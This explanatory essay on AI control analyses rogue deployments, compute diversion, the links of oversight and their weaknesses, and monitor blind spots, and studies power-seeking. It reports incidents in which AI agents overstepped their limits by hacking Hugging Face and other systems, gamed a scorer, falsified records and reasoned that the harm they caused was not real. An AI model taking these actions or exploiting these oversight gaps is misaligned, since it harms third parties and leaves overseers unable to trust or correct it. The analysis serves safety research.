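In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system showed what thousands of agents can do when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes.

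Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours. The true figure is probably lower, since OpenAI moved agents from other problems partway through. The 300 agents in the example provide 50,400 agent-hours a week, so they would need about four months to do as much. If 1% of a company's total compute ran 5,000 agents, those agents would need about a week.

An easier problem that OpenAI tried at the same time is a more worrying comparison. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, which 300 agents could provide in 17 hours and 60 agents in three and a half days. The comparison somewhat overstates what a rogue deployment could do, because OpenAI's staff chose the problems and used a model much more capable than those the public had. Even so, a rogue deployment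 could do serious intellectual work with a fairly small amount of diverted compute.

Estimates of the cost agree fairly well. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

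The run was not an example of unmonitored compute, since OpenAI says that it kept the agents isolated and monitored throughout, and its staff steered them, for instance by passing the best ideas from one group to another. But the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person more than three and a half years of full-time work. OpenAI could check the result without reading them because the agents produced a proof that could be verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. That check showed that the proof was right but couldn't show that the agents had done nothing else along the way, so OpenAI depended on its monitoring and isolation for that.

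### Inside the company or outside with stolen weights

A misaligned system that wanted compute of its own could look for it inside the company or could copy its weights to computers elsewhere.

| | Rogue deployment inside | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available | Part of a very large fleet, for as long as nobody notices | Whatever the thief owns, or the copy can rent or break into |
| Access to internal systems | Possibly code, experiments and the training of later models | None, unless somebody or something inside helps |
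| Ease of shutdown | The company can switch off its own chips | Somebody must find every copy and have the power to stop it |
| Chance of discovery | Continuing risk from monitors, staff and the cloud company | Highest during the theft, then lower if the copy stays quiet |

Compute outside the developer is plentiful in total but hard to get in bulk. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To get a hundred thousand chips, a stolen copy would probably have to deal with one of these companies or find a government to help it. Inside the developer, the chips are already running and many of them already hold the model's weights.

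In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Greenblatt judges that a rogue deployment inside the company could be substantially worse than a model stealing its own weights, because the deployment could have far more compute and could interfere with the company's work.

The strongest argument for the opposite view is that theft is permanent. A stolen copy can survive discovery, unlike a rogue internal deployment, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy. Greenblatt concedes that this might make it impossible for companies to pause or slow down AI development, since the copy would not pause with them, and that the copy might ally with a government that has plenty of compute but couldn't steal the model. Such an alliance would remove much of the internal deployment's main advantage.

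A stolen copy of a model may not need much compute to be dangerous. If 60 to 300 modern chips can run 300 agents, a moderately rich criminal group could host them. Greenblatt would give theft a higher priority if society were willing to pause AI development for more than five years, because there would then be more for a stolen copy to disrupt. One more copy would matter less if the weights were already public or many groups had stolen them.

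Whether theft or an inside deployment is worse depends largely on how long the inside deployment could last. METR's finding from early 2026 that companies could end a large one if they made it a priority supports the view that theft was the more serious danger at that time. That finding becomes less reassuring as agents take over more of the work, although Greenblatt himself calls the viability of rogue deployments inside a company "quite unclear".

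### Would anybody miss the chips?

One objection to the scenario is that chips are too valuable to disappear unnoticed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When people are queuing for every chip, a missing one delays someone's experiment, and that person has a reason to complain.

The objection is convincing for large diversions of compute. In Greenblatt's example of a company that has lost control of its core operations, an AI system uses 25% of the compute and can tamper with any job. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, 25% would cost nearly $2.5 billion a quarter, and even 1% would cost nearly $100 million. Someone would very likely ask where the money had gone, unless the AI systems also wrote the accounts.

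It is much less convincing for small ones. At the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run, about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, 300 agents would write roughly a billion tokens a day, which would cost about $53,000 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's heaviest internal users each use up to $23,000 worth a day for legitimate reasons, so 300 rogue agents would cost about as much as two or three of those users.

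Scarcity also helps people discover diverted computing power less than one might expect, because a researcher whose job runs slowly will usually suspect a software fault, a broken machine or a colleague with higher priority. The ROME team needed its chips for training, yet it still learned of the diversion from a firewall. I therefore expect scarcity to limit how much computing power an agent could take, but to do little to stop it from taking a small amount.

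### When experiments set the pace

Another objection is that extra agents may achieve little. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the whole process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. If experiments take 40% of a research project's time, and thinking and coding take the rest, then unlimited agents could at best cut the thinking and coding to nothing. The experiments would still take 40% of the original time, so the project would go at most 2.5 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, which suggests that experiments are a constraint.

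This matters most if a rogue deployment is trying to build a better successor. Three hundred agents with no chips for experiments could write a lot of training code but couldn't find out which of it worked.

Other work depends much less on experiments. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed to reason, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Searching software for security flaws or studying how a company makes decisions requires the same things. A rogue deployment could do a lot of this work with a small amount of diverted compute. To improve its own successor, it would also have to take chips for experiments, and the more it took, the more likely somebody waiting for those chips would notice.

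## Alignment oversight: what it consists of and how much there is

A company's alignment oversight consists of the people, tools and powers it uses to detect and stop misaligned behaviour. A researcher who is short of chips may notice a large diversion of compute, but the company needs a more dependable way to catch such behaviour.

Suppose an agent at an AI company quietly changes a safety test so that a later model will pass it. The company prevents the harm only if five things go right. A monitor or a person must see the session in which the agent makes the change (coverage) and flag it as suspicious (detection). Somebody who understands the test must look at the flag and recognise the problem (review). That person must be able to stop the agent and undo the change, or reach someone who can (authority). All this must happen before the company relies on the altered test (speed).

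### Alignment, security and testing before release

Alignment is a property of an AI system, while oversight is something the organisation running it does. An aligned agent would do no deliberate harm even if nobody watched it, but if nobody did, there would be little evidence that it was aligned. Good oversight can make a misaligned agent safe enough to use, as long as the agent can't evade that oversight.

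Security against thieves and hackers shares some tools with oversight, as when Alibaba's firewall exposed ROME, but a company can be good at one and poor at the other. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's internal security played no part. The tests ran in an outside firm's environment where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. The failure was partly due to weak oversight. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did in each session.

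Oversight deals with what a model does in real work, rather than in the staged situations used to test it before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

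### How the links multiply

The chance of stopping a harmful act in time is the five links' probabilities multiplied together. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the links above it have held.

| Link | What has to happen | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A monitor or person sees the session | 95% | 95% |
| Detection | The monitor or person flags the act | 80% | 76% |
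| Review | A competent person recognises the problem | 70% | 53% |
| Authority | Somebody with the power to stop it agrees to | 95% | 51% |
| Speed | The stop comes before the harm | 60% | 30% |

Each link works at least 60% of the time, but the company stops the act in time only 30% of the time. Perfect coverage would raise that total to 32%, while raising speed from 60% to 90% would raise it to 45%. A company that advertises near-complete coverage may therefore be describing a link that it would gain little by improving.

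A takeover would probably require many acts, which helps the company if its monitor misses acts at random. If each act had a 30% chance of being stopped, an agent would get through ten of them only about 3% of the time. But if the monitor never recognises a certain kind of act, repeating that act doesn't make the agent any more likely to be stopped.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of its monitoring in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read internal coding sessions after they ended, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. It looked for behaviour that didn't fit the user's intent or the company's rules. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, which went to safety and security staff, and many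 of these came from employees testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

That zero is only mildly reassuring. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and some that they would probably have missed. But employees can only report what they see, so the monitor could catch all of those cases and still miss well-hidden misbehaviour. It also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI noted that this was easier than monitoring real work in several respects. The company could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use. The five months ended before agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July.

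Less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, which could still mean tens of thousands of sessions out of tens of millions. These sessions weren't a random sample, since most came from custom or local setups. Newer claims of near-complete coverage have limits too. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI now reports monitoring its models across "most" deployment settings, and that Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

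Agents have sometimes run without monitoring. In one case at Anthropic, unmonitored agents were working on a sensitive computing cluster when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out about these agents because of the deletion, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own document. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. By the end of August, the company had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

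### Anthropic's 50 reviews a week

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Automated systems filter and summarise these flags, and people review about 50. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it does say that its monitors flag one or two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues work out the share that people review:

transcripts per week = 100,000 / (0.001 to 0.002) = 50 million to 100 million

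share reviewed = 50 / (50 million to 100 million) = 0.00005% to 0.0001%

The calculation is sound, but it uses rounded figures from two documents and leaves out a lot of human attention. Engineers see much of what their own agents do, and Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person. A contents list in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes informal monitoring by staff, monitoring of code changes and security monitoring, as well as the automated system. The 50 transcripts were also selected as suspicious, so they should be far more informative than 50 chosen at random. The 0.0001% figure is best read as the share of transcripts that reach dedicated human safety review on one platform.

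For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions reached such review, which appears to be at least ten times the share at Anthropic. The weekly numbers are similar, however, because OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months average about 46 a week, compared with Anthropic's 50. The companies count different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the number of reviews depends more on how many reviewers a company has than on how much its agents do.

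The step from 100,000 flags to 50 reviews deserves more attention than the share of all transcripts that people review. Suppose 100 transcripts each week contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitors flag 80 of them along with 99,920 harmless ones. If people picked 50 flags at random each week, they would find a transcript with serious misbehaviour about once every six months. Whether people find such transcripts therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automated steps choose which flags they see. Pistillo and colleagues say that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review.

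People also misjudge the problems they are shown. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, which are the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Human reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. In the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for repair.

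### From flag to stop

OpenAI has disclosed a case in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Detection took less than a tenth of the total time, so publishing only detection times would have made the company's response look much faster than it was. The delay might have occurred because the case was hard to understand, or because the reviewer had to find somebody else to end the run.

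A single agent writing at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run would produce about 370,000 tokens in 2.5 hours, roughly as much text as three novels. An agent that held 10,000 chips for all 168 minutes of the OpenAI case would have had 28,000 chip-hours, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example of strong oversight.

Anthropic's human reviewers almost always review a session within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. An agent that kept 10,000 chips for a full week would have 1.68 million chip-hours, much closer to the 7.2 million in the example of weak oversight.

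Automatic stopping can remove most of this delay. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that labels actions in its testing environments as allowed or suspicious. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can stop only the actions it recognises, and each false alarm ends a legitimate task. Blocking monitors generally stop a single action and leave the agent running. Pistillo and colleagues expect stricter blocking to slow the work down.

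Human review also has little spare capacity for an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in a crisis, but doubt that the extra speed would be enough in a severe one.

### When agents take over the work, the review and the decisions

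The five links weaken at different times as a company automates its research. Pistillo and colleagues call this automation "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

Automation has gone furthest in execution, and its effect on oversight is mixed. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap" between how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more code and experiments to check, while people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. It can also narrow the gap because agents leave much fuller records than people do, a company can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept, and researchers who no longer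 write code have more time to check it. The company decides whether they use the time for this. Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation may be able to oversee its agents well and still choose not to, because of cost or neglect.

Once agents do the reviewing, people see mainly what the monitors show them. The companies' agents already generate data and environments for testing other models, and summarise and analyse the results. The same kind of system may therefore do a piece of work, judge it and write the summary that a person reads. That person will find it much harder to correct a mistake in the review, because they may never see the evidence.

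Agents have taken over decisions less than any other part of the work. When they also choose the research questions, they gain authority and their misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. OpenAI's monitor compares an agent's behaviour with what the user wanted, but if the agent picked its own project, there are no instructions to compare its behaviour with. For example, an agent could favour model designs that are hard to monitor, and this might look like an ordinary difference of scientific opinion.

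Requiring a person to approve decisions may not help much. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents helped experts make research judgements. In 86% of cases, the experts chose the option that their agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 they will become able to run AI research without any people.

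### How the companies compare

The latest independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the two areas closest to oversight: existential safety, which includes internal monitoring and control, and governance and accountability, which includes company structure and whistleblower protection.

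| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three companies with the most compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, also have the three best overall grades. This fits the idea that companies with plentiful compute are somewhat less likely to have weak oversight. Meta and xAI are the worrying cases, since each had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents and got an F for existential safety.

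The reviewers also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, and they urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Someone who reviews an agent's work and can end its run within minutes may have no say over whether the company keeps using the model.

These grades are at best a rough guide to internal oversight. Only one of the 37 indicators directly covers internal monitoring and control, and the evidence ends on 3 June, before the July incidents. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and what companies chose to disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. An F may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as poor practice, although a company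 that keeps its oversight secret gives outsiders little reason to trust it.

### Does a tiny human share mean weak oversight?

Reading more transcripts at random would achieve little, so the 0.0001% figure does not prove that nobody is in control. Suppose Anthropic's reviewers ignored the flags and read 50 random transcripts a week. If they found no misbehaviour in a year's sample of 2,600, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 0.12% of transcripts (three divided by the sample size, a standard statistical rule). With 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, there could still be as many as 58,000 to 115,000 transcripts with misbehaviour every week. Ten times as many reviewers would lower that limit only to between 5,800 and 11,500.

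People can't find rare misbehaviour at this scale without good monitors, and there is some evidence that the monitors are good. A METR researcher playing a misaligned AI inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors also read the models' reasoning.

Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its August risk report. The blogger thezvi summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report* as the claim that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that the company would catch it at least once. He doubts that Anthropic would notice. By his account, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The earliest of the three resulting incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three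 months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic's monitoring covered too little at the time, but weaker evidence that its monitors were bad at detecting misbehaviour. The company had been reviewing only a sample of such transcripts. It began a full search on July 23 and reported the three incidents a week later.

Shared blind spots are a more serious objection, because better coverage doesn't fix them. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches, or a close relative with similar training, may accept the same bad arguments or miss the same kinds of sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues also raise the possibility that monitors could collude with the agents. Suppose a company uses two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an act only 1% of the time, but if their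 blind spots are identical, both miss it 10% of the time and the second monitor adds nothing. Using models from different developers might help, although many of them are trained on similar data.

Oversight can therefore be strong even if humans do only a small share of it, provided that the monitors rarely miss anything serious and their mistakes differ from the agents'. The companies have not shown that either condition holds. Outsiders have tested some monitors by planting faults in agents' work, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

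## Whether AI systems take resources and access they were not given

Weak monitoring and slow review matter only if agents sometimes try to do things their overseers would refuse. The first premise of the takeover argument is that they do, and there are two common explanations. The first, which predates today's models, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. The second, simpler one is that developers reward agents in training for appearing to finish tasks, and taking extra resources or access sometimes helps them do that. Both predict that agents will take things nobody gave them, but they differ on when agents will do it and when they will stop.

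### The theory of resource-seeking

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the theory in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would let it examine more moves, and it can't play if somebody switches it off. Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because it follows from pursuing the goal effectively.

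The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed intermediate aims that help with almost any goal, including preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also argued that a modest goal does not stop an agent from seeking more resources if it loses nothing by doing so. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use any amount of resources to check that there are 32.

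A simple calculation shows why the thesis is appealing. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent's goal makes one of them, chosen at random, the best. One action leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later among the other nine. The second action is better for nine of the ten possible goals. Acquiring money, compute or access is often like the second action because it keeps more outcomes within reach.

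J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, used decision theory to test the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He found no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including gaining resources. Gallow concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

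The bias towards keeping options open can still favour taking resources, but only when they widen the agent's choices. If the second action in the example kept only two of three possible outcomes open, it would be better for two goals out of three, so the bias would be much weaker. Stealing resources can also narrow an agent's choices, since its developer may retrain or delete it.

A larger difficulty is that nobody picks a real system's goals at random. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and extra compute and access help with many of these. They also train agents to respect limits, and we can't predict from the theory what an agent will do when finishing a task conflicts with respecting a limit.

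### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, an automated check usually decides whether an attempt at a task earns a reward. An agent can pass the check by doing the task, by making the task look done or by tampering with the check. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did to pass.

Impossible tasks are especially harmful in training. If a setup mistake leaves a task with no honest solution, every attempt that earns a reward must have cheated. Suppose 2% of 100,000 training tasks are impossible and agents attempt each task 100 times. If only 1% of the attempts at impossible tasks cheat successfully, training will reward cheating 2,000 times.

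An agent trained in this way may just have a habit of getting past obstacles, without wanting power or even thinking about rewards. Anthropic calls this "persistence" and defines it as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when Claude can't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A model that learns to be persistent in some tasks may also be persistent in others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread into wider misbehaviour but not how often it does so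 in ordinary training.

### METR's assessment in the spring of 2026

METR looked for both kinds of behaviour when it assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information, such as how they used those models. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to test what the agents could do. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure.

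To judge what agents would attempt, METR collected incidents from the companies' public reports, from private disclosures and from its own tests. It scored each incident on two scales:

- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended, for example by breaking out of a closed environment or using resources not meant for it.
- **Deceptiveness** is how much the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, for example by lying to the user or erasing records.

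An agent would score only on overreach if it openly took ten extra chips, and only on deceptiveness if it stayed within its limits but lied about its results. A takeover would probably require a lot of both overreach and deceptiveness.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to complete it. But it knew of no egregious action by an agent to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This pattern is consistent with METR's finding that agents plausibly had the motive for a minimal rogue deployment, since an agent might start unauthorised helpers just to finish a hard task. METR also found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering, which fits its view that they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

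In artificial scenarios, researchers give a model a made-up situation and watch what it does. Anthropic earlier found models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. METR gave such demonstrations little weight. They can show that a model is able to make a harmful choice, but researchers often design the situation to make that choice tempting.

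METR found no attempt by AI agents to gain power, which is some evidence that there was none. This evidence is weaker than it looks because METR relied partly on what the companies had noticed and chosen to share, and because an agent with a long-term plan would have good reason to hide it. But agents that were bad at hiding their actions would probably have left some trace.

### The attack on Hugging Face

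In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of secret data to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them in particular started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but these agents found each other in the process.

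One agent set up an unauthorised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and a single coordinating agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the data in the wrong way, so they looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR found that this seemed to matter more to them than stealing correct answers.

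About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly took part. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

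Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up. The data the agents had within hours would therefore have been accepted.

The agents used login details that other people had left exposed, ran code on a cloud computer that someone else was renting, and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. They also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, mostly in small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reason was to trick the automated scorer, not people, but the false records would also have misled anyone who relied on them.

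Next, on July 19, a different internal model, from the Astra family, took part in compromising OpenAI's own research systems, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI says that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity the same day and stopped its hacking tests, and the next day it connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack.

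Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Training may have strengthened the habit if agents that used the boards earned more rewards, but no outsider has established whether this happened. It is one of the questions METR wants investigators to answer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

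METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on help from AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The main account of what happened is probably sound, because METR had both the messages and the reasoning of the agents under investigation, but the percentages are rough.

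### Break-ins during other tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the three break-ins it had reported in July and a fourth it had found since. The four break-ins involved seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In every run, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which needed a phone number to open an account. It had no money to buy one, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found another way to open an account and published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour, since the model tried to get money to help with its goal, but it did so only to buy one phone number for its task.

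Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation. In July Anthropic had accepted that Claude believed this, but it later decided that the claim was too strong. When researchers re-ran parts of the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could cause harm).

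The explanation based on rewards does not fit the biased reasoning well. Anthropic looked for the cause in training and found examples of such reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Biased reasoning also weakens monitoring, one of the main defences against a misaligned agent. A new monitor that reads agents' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the harm was not real.

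Other developers had similar problems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a security flaw in another company's service.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a firm that builds hacking tests for AI developers, describes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of four separate failures to contain a model. They are better evidence about the models themselves, because the four companies had trained different systems and each system took the opportunity.

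How often models behave like this depends heavily on the situation. In Anthropic's first search, six of about 141,000 runs with possible internet access led to a break-in, roughly one in 23,500. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and deliberately left it online, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two counts use different standards and different models, but those differences cannot plausibly explain a nearly 5,000-fold gap. A low average across all of a company's sessions is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will do when it is stuck on a hard task and has a way out of its environment.

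### Unintended actions in everyday work

All the break-ins described so far happened in tests of hacking ability. The developers had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that their public models have. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) partly supports that view. It covers a wider range of work and describes milder behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were significantly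 less severe than the break-ins.

In one related case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The model gained nothing from this, which illustrates that some unintended actions are just poor judgement. Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

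The October cases matter more for where they happened than for the harm they did. Agents can work around restrictions even when nobody has told them to hack. Most agents in an AI company do ordinary research and engineering, and they constantly encounter restrictions in that work.

### Finishing a task or gaining power

The two explanations of resource-seeking make different predictions, which the table compares with the incidents of 2026.

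| | If agents want lasting power | If agents want to pass the task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they overreach | Whenever they can get away with it | Mostly when the task is hard or impossible | Mostly hard or impossible tasks |
| What they take | Anything of general use | Whatever seems to help with the task | Money for a phone number, clues about a scorer, but also administrator rights |
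| Whom they deceive | People who could stop them | Whoever or whatever grades them | Mainly an automated scorer |
| When they stop | Never, if they can help it | When they pass or the task ends | No known effort to continue for its own sake |

The evidence fits the second explanation much better. ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, fits it less well, because mining had no obvious use for its task. The administrator rights are also ambiguous, because they would be useful both for fooling a scorer and for controlling the company. But METR looked at the work the main coordinator assigned, and every kind it found concerned the test, shared tools or the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four, in which it saw no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

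Most of this evidence comes from agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 shows how misleading that can be. The evidence is stronger when the agents' actions support the same conclusion. For example, agents that secretly wanted to control OpenAI would have been foolish to spend days on a conspicuous attack against another company for a test score.

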